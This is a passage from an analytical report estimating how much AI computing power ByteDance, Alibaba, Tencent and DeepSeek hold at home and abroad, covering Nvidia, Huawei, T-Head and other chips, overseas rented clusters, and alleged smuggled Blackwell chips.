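The weakest assumption is the share of the older chips, for which there is no good public evidence. That share matters because the older chips make up half of the 441,000 and are the ones suited to training. The 300,000 to 750,000 H20s are more useful to ByteDance than their H100e score suggests, because the company needs so much inference for its recommendation models and for Doubao, China's most popular chatbot. Caijing reported that ByteDance offered less than a tenth of its computing power to outside customers through its cloud business, Volcano Engine.

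The range leaves out H200s, smuggled chips and Chinese chips, so ByteDance's total in mainland China is probably higher. If ByteDance had the same share of mainland China's AI compute as of its data-centre capacity, about a fifth, it would have 364,000 H100e. The real figure could be much lower, because many of ByteDance's servers store and deliver video and have no AI chips.

### Johor and the Oracle clusters

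ByteDance can rent chips abroad that Nvidia is not allowed to sell to it in China. It first did this in the United States, where it rented Nvidia's best chips from Oracle, The Information reported.

Most of the later growth was in Southeast Asia. In *How Oracle Is Winning the AI Compute Market*, Ontiveros, Patel and Nishball (2025) judged that ByteDance was Oracle's largest customer for AI chips and used them on a scale comparable to that of the big American cloud companies. They expected the two companies' largest joint cluster to reach 600 to 700 megawatts by mid-2026, and possibly 2 gigawatts by 2028. Its growth helped turn the area around Singapore, the Malaysian state of Johor and the Indonesian island of Batam into what they called the world's second-largest AI data-centre hub.

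Several companies are involved in each of these sites. DayOne, which was called GDS International until January 2025, develops the buildings and leases them out. ByteDance is its largest customer by committed power, and Oracle is its second largest. Oracle installs its own servers in the space it leases and rents them out. Most people in the industry believe that ByteDance also rents the bulk of Oracle's AI chips in Southeast Asia.

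Epoch AI's *DayOne Nusajaya* (2026) covers the Johor campus that best fits the description of the joint cluster. From satellite images, cooling equipment and company statements, it estimates that the campus held 34,000 H100e at the end of 2024, 282,000 in January 2026 and 584,000 in October 2026. It also estimates that the chips are H100s and Nvidia's Blackwell-generation B300s. If the first two buildings contain only H100s and the rest only B300s, and a B300 counts for about 2.5 H100s, as a B200 does, the October 2026 total corresponds to roughly 34,000 H100s and 220,000 B300s.

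The October figure is a projection. In April, construction was still under way at the edges of the last four buildings, and Epoch AI allowed three months to finish them and three more to bring them to full capacity. Epoch AI lists the owner of the chips as unknown. Oracle probably owns many of them, but no public document confirms this or shows how much of the campus ByteDance uses. At 473 megawatts of computing equipment, the site is smaller than the cluster Ontiveros and colleagues forecast, but Epoch AI excludes three older buildings that the forecast may have included.

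ByteDance is also the main tenant of a Bridge Data Centres campus elsewhere in Johor. Malaysia's trade minister announced that ByteDance would invest another 1.5 billion ringgit ($317 million) there, according to the trade publication DCD. That is under 2% of the $17.9 billion that Epoch AI estimates for Nusajaya. Bloomberg's *Oracle Said to Advance Indonesia Cloud Services Plan* (2025) reported that Oracle agreed to lease DayOne buildings on Batam that could support at least 120 megawatts. At Nusajaya's ratio of computing to power, 120 megawatts would support about 150,000 H100e. ByteDance is an obvious potential user, though Oracle is the only tenant.

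### Aolani Cloud

The terms of a second Malaysian arrangement are clearer. In March 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that ByteDance was working with Aolani Cloud, a company founded in late 2023, to deploy 500 racks of 72 Blackwell chips each. These 36,000 B200s are equal to about 90,000 H100e. Aolani would own and operate the cluster and buy the servers from Aivres, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's ByteDance to access 36,000 Blackwell GPU cluster through Malaysia cloud operator*. Reuters reported that ByteDance intended to use the cluster for research and development outside China and to meet demand from customers around the world.

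The hardware for the new cluster would cost about $2.5 billion, while Aolani had only about $100 million worth at the time. The first payments had reportedly been made, but it is unclear who is paying. ByteDance had rented H100s from Aolani since February 2025. Nvidia had no objection to the deal. US rules generally let it ship chips to Malaysia without a licence until 19 November 2026, when new requirements for Malaysia and for data centres that serve Chinese companies took effect, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). ByteDance was also considering a cluster of more than 7,000 B200s in Indonesia, equal to about 18,000 H100e.

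These sites allow only a wide estimate of the computing power ByteDance could use abroad in autumn 2026, from about 140,000 to about 675,000 H100e. The low figure assumes that ByteDance had half of the Nusajaya buildings that looked complete in January and that Aolani had installed nothing. The high figure assumes that it had the whole campus at Epoch AI's October level and the full Aolani cluster. Neither figure includes Virginia, Batam, Europe or the smaller sites.

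The high case is probably too high. King estimates, based on press reports up to May 2026, that all Chinese companies together likely rent about 670,000 H100e from cloud providers. ChinaTalk's median of about 1 million makes the high case more plausible, but that estimate depends heavily on the size of the Johor cluster. Even so, most of the range for ByteDance's chips abroad is above the highest estimate for its legally bought Nvidia chips at home. The chips abroad are also newer and much better at training. ByteDance's position as the largest private user of AI compute therefore depends heavily on machines it doesn't own.

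### Huawei, Cambricon and Iluvatar

At home, ByteDance has been moving to Chinese suppliers, partly because Beijing has barred Nvidia chips from the company's new data centres. Feng reported in May 2026 that ByteDance was giving domestic chips a larger share of its budget.

ByteDance uses Huawei's Ascend chips for training and chips from Cambricon, a Beijing designer, for more demanding inference, according to Lv and Chen in *ByteDance Seeks to Buy More Chinese AI Chips*. They reported in June 2026 that it was negotiating to buy 50,000 chips from a third supplier, Shanghai's Iluvatar CoreX, mostly for high-volume inference, though the talks also covered a series for training. On the same day, Liu (2026) reported that ByteDance had already bought tens of thousands of Iluvatar processors at a favourable price. The two reports may describe different stages of one deal, so adding their figures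 could count the same chips twice.

An order of 50,000 chips would nearly equal the total Iluvatar had shipped to all customers by the middle of 2025, about 53,000 AI chips, but it would be small for ByteDance. At about 0.18 H100e per Iluvatar chip, based on ChinaTalk's figures, the order would provide 9,000 H100e, a tenth of the planned Aolani cluster. Cambricon can't supply the difference either, since ChinaTalk puts its sales to all buyers at about 44,000 H100e.

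Only Huawei has sold enough chips to add much to ByteDance's computing power. Every 100,000 Ascend 910Cs would add 77,000 H100e, nearly as much as the low estimate for all of ByteDance's legally bought Nvidia chips in mainland China. No reliable public figure exists for how many Ascends ByteDance has received.

Inference is easier than training to move to Chinese chips. Li Yuxuan, who heads AI infrastructure technology at the Chinese AI company ModelBest, told Lv and Chen that large internet firms need far more chips for inference than for training, and that inference demands less of each chip. But Yicai's *ByteDance Trains AI Models on Chinese Chips* reported in December 2026 that ByteDance had also used Chinese-made chips to complete pre-training, the first and usually the most expensive stage of training, for its Seed-OSS models. This is better evidence than any purchase order that ByteDance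 can use such chips for serious work, but it doesn't show that they could replace the Blackwell chips abroad for its largest models.

ByteDance will probably shift further toward domestic chips. After the new US restrictions, it decided to move part of its 2027 budget for Nvidia chips and computing services to domestic alternatives, four people told Reuters (*Tencent, Alibaba, and ByteDance shift Nvidia budgets to domestic chips*, AsiaOne, 2026). It plans to spend more on its own processors and keep buying from Huawei and Cambricon. ByteDance had not settled the amounts, and limited Chinese production could prevent it from getting all the chips it wants (*Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance reportedly shift AI chip budgets to domestic suppliers*, TechNode, 2026).

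### ByteDance's own processors

Reports of ByteDance's in-house chip seem to describe more than one product. Tom's Hardware, in its article on the H200 plan, mentioned two AI processors that ByteDance was developing with the American designer Broadcom and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC, and expected them in 2026. As of June 2026, ByteDance was reportedly still developing inference chips, according to eWeek's *ByteDance AI Chip Shift Tests US Export Controls in China* (2026).

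A separate project with the American chipmaker Qualcomm is due in early 2027. *ByteDance targets early next year for next-generation CPU* (Chen, 2026) identifies it as a CPU, the general-purpose processor that runs a server's software and feeds work to its AI chips. *ByteDance is quietly building its own chip to escape Nvidia's grip entirely* (Udinmwen, 2026) describes what appears to be the same project as an AI accelerator. Chen's account is probably right, since it came first and drew directly on people who knew of the project. If so, the Qualcomm chip will not add to ByteDance's H100e total.

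ByteDance may have trouble getting its AI processors made in large numbers. US restrictions limit Chinese designers' access to advanced factories overseas, and Chinese factories already have more orders than they can fill. Substrates, the small layered boards that connect a chip to the rest of the machine, are also in short supply. Wang (2026) reports in *ByteDance's China AI chip push hits substrate shortage* that ByteDance is preparing to spend 100 billion yuan a year on substrates by 2030 and is competing for supply with Huawei's chip-design arm and Hygon. That sum is as large as ByteDance's entire H200 plan for 2026, although a substrate normally accounts for only a small part of a chip's cost. Either ByteDance expects to make far more chips than any Chinese company has so far, or the 100 billion yuan covers much more than substrates.

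## Alibaba and Tencent: purchases and in-house chips

Like ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent relied heavily on Nvidia chips and now have to find replacements. Alibaba designs processors at its subsidiary T-Head and runs them throughout its cloud business. Tencent depends more on outside suppliers, and its largest Chinese supplier is Huawei. Unlike ByteDance, both companies are publicly listed and so disclose their capital spending, but neither publishes how many AI chips it owns.

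### Capital spending

| Period | Alibaba, billion yuan | Tencent, billion yuan |
|---|---|---|
| July–September 2025 | 31.5 | 13.0 |
| January–June 2026 | 94.6 | 84.7 |
| July–September 2026 | 50.5 | 81.4 |
| January–September 2026 | 145.0 | 166.2 |

The Alibaba figures come from the company's *Announcement of the March Quarter 2026 Results* (2026) and *Announcement of the June Quarter 2026 Results* (2026), and from 东方财富网's *阿里巴巴：截至2026年9月30日止季度 资本支出504.77亿元* (2026). The Tencent figures come from 东方财富网's *腾讯第三季度资本开支同比增长超500% 国产算力链迎战略机遇期* (2026).

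Tencent seems to have overtaken Alibaba in capital spending, although their figures are not quite comparable. Alibaba reports capital spending as a cash outflow, whereas Tencent's 81.4 billion yuan for the third quarter is more than the 65.1 billion it paid out, according to *腾讯称资本开支2027年仍将处于峰值，已通过国内供应链增加算力* (郑, 2026). The 65.1 billion is the fairer match for Alibaba's 50.5 billion, and Tencent is still ahead for that quarter.

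Neither company's spending total is a good guide to the number of chips installed. Tencent's includes land, offices and intellectual property. Yicai Global's *Tencent’s Capex to Remain at Peak Levels Through 2027* (2026) also reports unusually high prepayments to suppliers in the second and third quarters, so some of the money paid for equipment that had not yet arrived. Alibaba attributed part of its increase to higher component prices and part to ordinary processors, which AI agents need in large numbers. Its spending in the June quarter was 75% higher than a year earlier, but the number of AI chips it bought probably rose by less.

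Alibaba is nevertheless well ahead of its own schedule. In February 2025 it promised to invest more than 380 billion yuan in AI and cloud infrastructure over three years. The gap between its operating cash flow and its free cash flow, which is almost entirely capital spending, came to 123 billion yuan in the year to March 2026. Adding the next two quarters gives:

123 + 68 + 50 = 241 billion yuan

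The 241 billion is 63% of the promised sum, spent in about half the time, although it also covers some spending outside AI and cloud. Alibaba raised HK$80 billion by selling new shares in August 2026 to help pay for the rest, according to 饶 (2026) in *云业务利润倍增、千问百亿投入，阿里Q3资本开支504.77亿*.

TechNode's *Alibaba unveils Zhenwu V900 AI chip* (2026) reported that Alibaba announced in September 2026 that its cloud would have 20 gigawatts of data-centre capacity by 2032. All of China's data centres together have a little over 24 gigawatts today. Two months after the announcement, Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, told investors that the company might lower the target because of new export controls on computing. He also cut the forecast for cloud revenue growth in the next financial year from 50% to 30–45%, according to *外卖翻篇，阿里把钱砸向AI* (王, 2026).

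### Nvidia chips and the ByteDance resale

The best available estimate of Alibaba's and Tencent's Nvidia chips starts from what ByteDance does not have. Nvidia's legal sales to China come to about 441,000 H100e, and ByteDance probably holds 20 to 50% of that. In early 2025 the three firms together asked for about as many H20s as Nvidia had shipped to all its Chinese customers in the previous year, so they evidently made up most of the market. If they hold three-quarters of the legally bought chips, Alibaba and Tencent have between 25 and 55% of the total:

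Low: 25% × 441,000 ≈ 110,000 H100e

High: 55% × 441,000 ≈ 240,000 H100e

The three-quarters figure is an assumption. The joint request may exaggerate the three companies' usual share, because they made it while rushing to buy chips before an expected ban.

Dividing the chips between the two firms is harder still. There is no strong evidence for an even split, which would give each 55,000 to 120,000 H100e. Alibaba may well have more, because it rents chips to many other companies. In its June-quarter results, Alibaba cites an Omdia report that puts its share of China's AI cloud market at 38.1% in 2025.

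Later purchases have changed little. By June 2026 about ten Chinese companies had US approval to buy H200s, according to eWeek, but few of the chips have reached the mainland. ChinaTalk mentions a pending Alibaba order for AMD's MI308X, which counts as about 0.66 H100e, but gives no quantity.

Tencent may also have bought Nvidia chips from ByteDance. The Caijing report on ByteDance's stockpile, which ByteDance denied, put these purchases at about 2 billion yuan in the first quarter of 2025, mostly for H20s. Tencent needed the chips for AI products such as its chatbot Yuanbao, according to Chen. Alibaba reportedly bought some from ByteDance too.

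If the report was right, the sale was small. Two billion yuan was then about $274 million. At the two prices used earlier for ByteDance, $12,000 for a bare chip or $18,000 for a chip in a finished server, that would buy 15,000 to 23,000 H20s, or 2,300 to 3,400 H100e. This is at most 6% of the low estimate for Tencent's Nvidia chips. The chips would have been more useful to Tencent than that share suggests, because it was short of chips to run a chatbot and the H20 is good at inference. The resale would also make estimates based on orders less reliable, since chips that ByteDance ordered may now be in Tencent's data centres.

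### T-Head's chips and who owns them

T-Head had shipped 470,000 AI chips by February 2026, according to Caixin Global (2026). Quartz (2026) reported that the total for its Zhenwu line had passed 560,000 by May. ChinaTalk counts each chip as 0.15 H100e, which gives about 70,500 H100e for February and 84,000 for May.

T-Head's revenue suggests that 0.15 could be too high for some of the chips. TrendForce (2026), citing EE Times China, puts that revenue at more than 10 billion yuan a year. Between February and May, T-Head shipped about 30,000 chips a month, a rate of 360,000 a year. That works out to about 28,000 yuan ($4,000) per chip, a third of the price of an H20, although ChinaTalk rates the two chips the same. T-Head may be shipping many cheaper, weaker chips. It could also be charging its parent company a low internal price, in which case the revenue would be a poor guide to performance.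 However, 0.15 could be too low for some of the later shipments, which may include the stronger M890 that T-Head launched in May.

Most of the 470,000 chips that ChinaTalk describes as sold probably never left Alibaba's control. According to a transcript published by Futu, management said on the March earnings call that the chips had shipped "in real world business deployments through Alibaba Cloud". More than 60% served external customers, many of whom probably rent them.

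Alibaba may have sold some of the chips outright. If more than 60% of the 470,000 chips served outside customers, that is more than 282,000. Yet in its March-quarter results, Alibaba mentioned only "over 100,000" on its public cloud, which anyone can rent. If that number is close to 100,000, about 180,000 more served outside customers in other ways. They could be in clusters that Alibaba runs for a single client, or in machines that clients bought. 王 notes that Alibaba excludes income from "computing equipment solutions" when it reports recurring revenue from outside customers, which shows that it does sell such machines.

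These figures give a rough range for how many T-Head chips Alibaba itself owns. In the low case, it owns the 188,000 that served its own businesses and the 100,000 on its public cloud, and customers own the rest. In the high case, it owns every chip T-Head has shipped. If the proportions were the same in May, Alibaba had between 52,000 and 84,000 H100e of T-Head chips that month.

Combined with the even-split estimate for Nvidia chips, Alibaba's holdings in mainland China would be:

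Low: 55,000 + 52,000 ≈ 107,000 H100e

High: 120,000 + 84,000 ≈ 204,000 H100e

T-Head chips make up 30 to 60% of that stock, depending on which ends of the two ranges are right, so an estimate based only on Alibaba's Nvidia purchases would miss at least 30% of its computing power. The range leaves out smuggled chips and any that Alibaba bought from Huawei or other Chinese makers, and there is no good basis for estimating either.

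By August 2026 more than 650 outside companies in over 20 industries, including internet and financial firms, were using T-Head's chips through Alibaba Cloud. More than 30 carmakers and developers of self-driving systems use the chips for research and development. State Grid and the Chinese Academy of Sciences, both public bodies, use clusters of T-Head's 810E. In November Wu named large state-owned enterprises as a source of strong demand for Alibaba's cloud, according to the call transcript in 中财网's *阿里巴巴电话会：正使用自研芯片训练下一代新模型，AI产品年化收入已超过100亿美元* (2026). He was speaking of cloud services in general, so his remark doesn't establish how many T-Head chips state-owned companies rent or buy. If Alibaba goes ahead with its plan to list T-Head on a stock exchange, the prospectus may give a better breakdown, since it would normally describe the largest customers.

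Alibaba can use T-Head and Nvidia chips side by side because its software assigns work across clusters with different makes of chip, so a customer's request can go to whichever chips are free. This works well for inference, where each request is a separate job, but not for a large training run.

### Training Qwen at home and abroad

Until recently T-Head's chips mostly did inference. In its results for the March quarter of 2026, Alibaba calls them "proprietary inference chips", but also says they speed up training. According to eWeek's third-hand account of a Financial Times report, Alibaba trained Qwen models on Nvidia chips in Southeast Asian data centres. The account doesn't specify which versions. 王 says Chinese developers normally trained models on foreign chips and then ran them on domestic ones.

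In November 2026 Wu announced that Alibaba was training the next generation of Qwen on T-Head chips, as TechNode's *Alibaba uses its own chips to train next-generation Qwen model* (2026) reported. The M890 was then T-Head's most advanced chip in volume production. Since August, Alibaba has offered it in "super nodes", groups of chips connected by links fast enough for the chips to work almost as one machine.

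The M890 appears strong enough for a serious training run, based on a rough calculation. Wccftech lists the chip at 0.6 PFLOPS in 16-bit arithmetic, so 10,000 of them could in theory perform 6 × 10¹⁸ operations per second. Meituan's run on domestic chips took about 10²⁵ operations and used 12 to 22% of its chips' rated capacity, by Cunningham's assumptions. At the same efficiency, 10,000 M890s would finish that run in three to five months. A flagship Qwen model would probably take longer, and if the M890 is only as fast as an A100, as Wccftech also suggests, the time would roughly double. But T-Head ships about 30,000 chips a month, so Alibaba could plausibly use several times 10,000 chips.

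How much of the training Alibaba has moved to its own chips remains unclear. Wu did not disclose the number of chips, and a company can truthfully say it is training a model on its own chips even if it uses them only for the later stages, which need less computing. The model was also unfinished when he spoke. ByteDance's Seed-OSS models are firmer evidence for training on Chinese chips in general, because ByteDance used Chinese chips to complete the compute-heavy first stage.

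Alibaba's plans suggest that it takes the change seriously. Wu expects T-Head to supply most of the company's additional AI chips from 2027. The best of them will go first to training Alibaba's own models and then to close partners, according to *阿里巴巴CEO吴泳铭：公司绝大部分新增AI芯片供给将以自研平头哥国产芯片为主* (陈, 2026). Using T-Head chips for training reverses the older pattern, in which domestic chips got the easier work. Alibaba will also buy chips from other Chinese makers for some of its internal inference.

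The plan depends on chips that T-Head has yet to make in volume:

| T-Head chip | Timing | H100e per chip |
|---|---|---|
| Zhenwu 810E | Public launch in January 2026 | 0.15 |
| Zhenwu M890 | Launched in May 2026 | 0.3–0.6 |
| Zhenwu V900 | Mass production due in early 2027 | 0.9–1.8 |
| J900 | Due in the third quarter of 2028 | Unknown |

The V900's estimated range is triple the M890's, because Wu promised three times the performance. If the estimate is right, the V900 would be about as strong as an H100 at worst and nearly twice as strong at best. It has 216 gigabytes of memory, more than twice as much as an H100, and directly supports 8-bit and 4-bit formats, according to *Alibaba says its new Zhenwu V900 is China’s most powerful AI chip* (2026). Alibaba has also brought production forward, having said in May that it expected the chip in mid-2027.

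Wu said that one cluster could hold up to 500,000 V900s, or 450,000 to 900,000 H100e. The lower figure is nearly as much as all the foreign chips China has bought legally, and the higher one matches ChinaTalk's total for every chip made in China so far. The cluster size is a design limit, and does not mean that anyone has ordered that many chips. T-Head had shipped only about 560,000 chips in total by May 2026, most of them far weaker than the V900, and Chinese factories cannot meet existing demand. Alibaba expects T-Head's supply to grow through 2027 and 2028. Wu told investors that domestic computing power was "developing faster than we expected", as quoted in Yicai Global's *China’s Alibaba to Use More Domestic Computing Power* (2026), but he was also cutting his growth forecast, which gave him good reason to sound confident.

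### Tencent's stockpile and its Chinese suppliers

Tencent's early response to the export controls was to rely on chips it already had. In May 2025, a month after the US government began to require a licence for the H20, Tencent's president, Martin Lau, told investors that the company had enough high-end chips to train several more generations of models. He did not say how many it had, so his statement cannot be converted into H100e.

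By November 2026 Lau was less comfortable. He said that Chinese companies now had less access to advanced computing overseas, whether they rented it or built it, and that Tencent's next model might take longer as a result. He was much less worried about inference, because he thought Tencent's models had become efficient enough for domestic chips to handle all of it.

James Mitchell, Tencent's chief strategy officer, added that domestic chips were producing far more tokens than the company would have thought possible a year earlier. 郑 reports that he cited Hy4 flash, one of Tencent's efficient models, as an example. Better software and leaner models can raise output substantially without more chips. A count in H100e does not reflect this improvement, so Tencent's capacity to serve users has probably grown faster than its chip stock.

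Most of the uncertainty about that stock comes from Huawei chips. One of the sources in a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne said Huawei was Tencent's largest domestic supplier in 2026 and would probably remain so in 2027. Neither company has published a quantity. Huawei's sales to all customers come to about 701,000 H100e. A tenth of that would give Tencent about 70,000 H100e, as much as T-Head's total shipments by February 2026, and a twentieth would give it 35,000. No public information shows which share is closer, and a range for Tencent's total holdings in mainland China would depend almost entirely on a guess about that share. The even-split figure of 55,000 to 120,000 H100e covers only Tencent's legally bought Nvidia chips.

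Tencent also backs Enflame, a Shanghai chip designer, and may shift more of its spending to Enflame. Enflame is much smaller than T-Head. ChinaTalk puts its shipments at about 80,000 chips through mid-2025, or 15,000 H100e. Even if Tencent had bought all of them, they would add only 13 to 27% to its estimated Nvidia stock. Enflame has presumably shipped more since then.

Tencent has less control over the chipmaker it backs than Alibaba has over T-Head. Alibaba can give Qwen T-Head's best chips before any customer gets them. Tencent has to compete for Huawei's Ascend chips with ByteDance, the state carriers and Huawei's own cloud, and Huawei cannot make enough for everyone. But Tencent can switch suppliers if one falls behind, while Alibaba has tied much of its future supply to a single design team, though both still depend on the same few factories.

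Nvidia chips seem to have been a minor part of Tencent's plans for 2027 even before the new US restrictions. Tencent had intended to spend at least 30 billion yuan on them that year, according to one of Reuters' sources. That is less than a fifth of its capital spending in the first nine months of 2026. The comparison is loose because the 30 billion includes rental, which normally doesn't count as capital spending, and much of the capital spending goes to things other than chips. Still, the plan left plenty of room for Chinese hardware, and Tencent is now also considering moving up to half of the 30 billion to domestic suppliers.

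### Chips abroad

Both firms use Nvidia chips outside mainland China, but the size of these holdings is the least certain part of the comparison. ChinaTalk's simulation of overseas computing allows for Alibaba and Tencent projects across Southeast Asia but gives only a combined total. AsiaOne reports that Alibaba had planned to spend more than Tencent on Nvidia chips and related hardware overseas, but does not give the amount.

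Tencent's 30 billion yuan, about $4.5 billion, would buy roughly 65,000 B200s at the $69,000 per chip that ByteDance's partner Aolani was due to pay in Malaysia. Those chips would amount to about 160,000 H100e, more than the high estimate for Tencent's Nvidia chips in China. If Tencent spent most of the money on rental, it could use even more chips in 2027, because it would pay for a year's use rather than the whole machine. However, this was a plan for 2027 and is not evidence of what Tencent was renting in 2026.

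The evidence does not support an H100e figure for Alibaba's or Tencent's overseas use, even after subtracting ByteDance's share from the national total. If Chinese companies use about 1.03 million H100e abroad and ByteDance uses 140,000 to 675,000 of that, between 355,000 and 890,000 is left for Alibaba, Tencent and all the others. With King's lower estimate of 670,000 H100e for all rentals, the remainder would be between zero and 530,000. Alibaba reportedly trained Qwen on overseas chips, so its share was not trivial.

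## DeepSeek's small stock of chips

DeepSeek trained its V3 model, released in December 2024, on 2,048 Nvidia H800s, about 2% of the low estimate for ByteDance's Nvidia chips in mainland China. It certainly has more chips than that. How many more is hard to say, because the public figures count chips at different stages:

| Chips | Date of figure | What it counts | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 A100s | 2024 | Installed in 2021 | 3,200 |
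| 2,048 H800s | December 2024 | Used for one training run | 2,000 |
| About 50,000 Nvidia Hopper chips | January 2025 | Accessible, some only on order | 24,500 |
| About 16,000 Huawei chips | 2026 | Allocation, from a leaked transcript | 6,600–12,300 |
| At least 160,000 Ascend 950DTs | September 2026 | Planned | 66,000–83,000 |

DeepSeek has disclosed chips totalling about 5,000 H100e. The A100s, all the Hopper chips and the full Huawei allocation would total about 40,000 H100e if they all exist and have arrived. Even that is less than half the low estimate for ByteDance.

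### Two months on 2,048 chips

*Fire-Flyer AI-HPC* (An, Bi and colleagues, 2024) describes DeepSeek's cluster of 10,000 A100s. The cluster dates from 2021, before the first US export controls and before DeepSeek became a separate company from its parent hedge fund, High-Flyer. It has about 1,250 servers with eight chips each.

High-Flyer saved money by buying the A100 as a card for ordinary servers instead of buying Nvidia's DGX machines. In tests, the cards reached about 83% of the speed of the chips in a DGX, but each server cost 60% as much. A simpler network helped to halve the price of the whole cluster. Adjusting for the lower speed reduces the cluster's total from 3,200 H100e to about 2,700.

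For V3, DeepSeek used newer chips. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives the training time in chip-hours, where one chip running for one hour counts as one. Pre-training took 2.664 million, teaching the model to handle longer texts took 119,000, and the final adjustments took 5,000. If all 2,048 chips ran throughout, the time needed was:

2,788,000 ÷ 2,048 ≈ 1,361 hours ≈ 57 days

The often-quoted training cost of $5.6 million is the same 2.788 million hours multiplied by an assumed rental price of $2 an hour. It excludes the cost of buying the chips and of earlier research and trial runs.

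Some analysts doubt the hours DeepSeek reported. ChinaTalk multiplies them by 1.5 in its demand estimate, arguing that Chinese laboratories have good reasons to understate their computing, since doing so makes them look efficient and hides how many chips they have. With that adjustment, the same cluster would have needed 85 days. But *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) used general formulas to predict the training time from the model's size and got about 2.5 million hours, slightly below DeepSeek's own figure. Anyone can check the size, because DeepSeek published the model. The amount of training text, 14.8 trillion tokens, is harder to verify, although it is close to the amount a standard rule gives for a model that large.

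The disclosed hours are therefore believable for one run, but they are a poor guide to how many chips DeepSeek needs, since a laboratory also has to test designs, repeat failed experiments and serve users. An and colleagues themselves wrote that AI developers need at least tens of thousands of chips, partly because researchers often train several models at once.

V3 took few chip-hours to train mainly because of its design. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) compares it with Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which took 30.84 million H100-hours, 11 times as many chip-hours as V3. Llama uses all of its 405 billion parameters for every token. V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only about 37 billion for each token, because it is a "mixture of experts", a model that divides most of its parameters into groups and uses only a few groups for each token. The two models trained on similar amounts of text,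 so by the usual rule of six operations per parameter per token, the difference between 405 billion and 37 billion explains nearly the whole elevenfold gap.

In *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025), DeepSeek contrasts its 2,048 chips with the clusters of tens or hundreds of thousands at companies such as Alibaba, ByteDance and Meta, and argues that careful design lets smaller teams compete on more equal terms. The comparison overstates DeepSeek's efficiency, because it sets the chips used for one model against clusters that may do many jobs. DeepSeek also publishes its methods, so a rival with 20 times as many chips can adopt them and keep most of its advantage.

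### The 50,000 Hopper chips

In January 2025 SemiAnalysis estimated that DeepSeek had access to about 50,000 chips of Nvidia's Hopper generation, which includes the H100, H800 and H20. Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, had claimed shortly before that DeepSeek had 50,000 H100s, and the two figures are easy to confuse. SemiAnalysis counted about 10,000 H800s and 10,000 H100s. That leaves some 30,000 H20s, which score far lower:

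10,000 + 10,000 + (30,000 × 0.15) = 24,500 H100e

SemiAnalysis was right to use the word "access", because DeepSeek shared the chips with High-Flyer, which also used them for trading. The chips were in more than one location, and some of the H20s were still on order. Three months later, the US government began to require a licence for the H20. If none of the H20s had arrived, the total would fall to 20,000 H100e.

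The H100s are the most disputed part of SemiAnalysis's estimate. Nvidia could never legally sell them to mainland China, so if DeepSeek had any, it must have smuggled them in or used them abroad. In June 2025 a senior US official told Reuters that DeepSeek had large volumes of H100s, but published no evidence. Nvidia replied that its own review pointed to lawfully bought H800s, not H100s. Nvidia had a commercial interest in that answer, since evidence of smuggling strengthens the case for tighter controls, and it knows little about where chips go when its customers resell them. Without the H100s and with all the H20s, SemiAnalysis's estimate would be 14,500 H100e.

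None of this contradicts the V3 report. If DeepSeek had 20,000 H800s and H100s, the final training run used about a tenth of them for two months, leaving the rest available for research and serving users.

### What trained V4

The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that Chinese authorities had encouraged DeepSeek to switch to Huawei's Ascend chips after the company's success that January. DeepSeek tried to train on them, but persistent technical problems kept it from completing a successful run, even with Huawei engineers at its office. It reportedly went back to Nvidia chips for training and kept Ascend for inference. The newspaper's sources said these problems were the main reason DeepSeek missed a planned May launch of its next model.

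DeepSeek released V4 in April 2026 in two versions, Pro with 1.6 trillion parameters and Flash with 284 billion (Zhang, *DeepSeek-V4 Officially Released and Open-Sourced*, 2026). Before the launch, Liu reported in *DeepSeek’s New AI Model Will Be a Victory for Huawei* that V4 would be able to run on Huawei's latest chips. Reuters' *China's DeepSeek V4 model will run on Huawei chips* (2026) added that DeepSeek had spent months rewriting parts of the code with Huawei and a second Chinese chip designer. Running on Huawei's Ascend chips means inference, and Huawei announced only that its Ascend systems were ready for V4 inference. The South China Morning Post noted that the best Chinese models still depended on American chips for training.

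A mixture-of-experts model constantly sends data between the chips that hold different groups of its parameters. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the company's own paper, describes a way to do this while the chips are calculating, so that they don't sit idle. DeepSeek tested the method on both Nvidia and Ascend chips and measured a speed-up of 1.5 to 1.73 times for ordinary inference, but these tests don't establish that it trained V4 on Ascends. The code it released with the paper was for Nvidia's CUDA.

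An experiment in mid-2026 does not provide such evidence, because DeepSeek did not do the work. James (2026), in *Huawei-led team claims it post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model*, reports that the team used about 1,000 Ascend 910Cs to adjust all of V4-Pro's parameters after DeepSeek had released the model. *SLAI T-Rex* (2026) appears to describe the same project, whose result the Shenzhen government announced. The experiment shows that Ascends can handle a model of this size in the later stages of training. Those stages took under 0.2% of V3's chip-hours, though the share has probably grown since then. Pre-training takes far longer, and DeepSeek reportedly failed to do it on Ascends in 2025.

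### The Blackwell allegations

If V4 was trained on Nvidia chips, DeepSeek may not have been allowed to have them. In December 2025 The Information, citing unnamed sources, alleged that DeepSeek was using smuggled Nvidia Blackwell chips to develop its next model. According to Bloomberg Law's *DeepSeek Has Used Banned Nvidia Chips, The Information Says* (2025), intermediaries allegedly installed the chips in data centres in countries where Nvidia could sell them, waited for the server companies to inspect the sites, then took the machines apart and shipped them to China. Nvidia said it had seen no proof of such "phantom data centers" and thought the scheme far-fetched, but would follow up any tip.

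In February 2026 a senior Trump administration official told Reuters that DeepSeek had trained its upcoming model on Blackwell chips, probably at a data centre in Inner Mongolia. The official would not say how the government knew. DeepSeek's own planned data centre in that region was not yet operating, so the chips would have to be at another site, perhaps a rented one.

DeepInfer, the inference software that DeepSeek released in December 2026, offers slight circumstantial evidence about which chips the company has. It supports Ascend 950s and Nvidia's "SM100" chips, according to *Domestic computing shares rise as DeepSeek open-sources inference code* (Chu, 2026). SM100 is Nvidia's label for Blackwell data-centre chips such as the B200, which US rules bar from China. DeepSeek may have written the Blackwell code for its own machines in China. It could equally have used chips abroad or written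 the code for foreign users, since many people who download its models have Blackwells.

Journalists and a government official have separately accused DeepSeek of using Blackwell chips, which makes it more likely than not that it used some. The accusations may share a source, though, and neither gives a reliable number of chips. The number matters because DeepSeek is so small that 10,000 B200s, at about 2.5 H100 equivalents each, would match the computing power of all the Hopper chips SemiAnalysis estimates it has.

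### Serving users with Ascend

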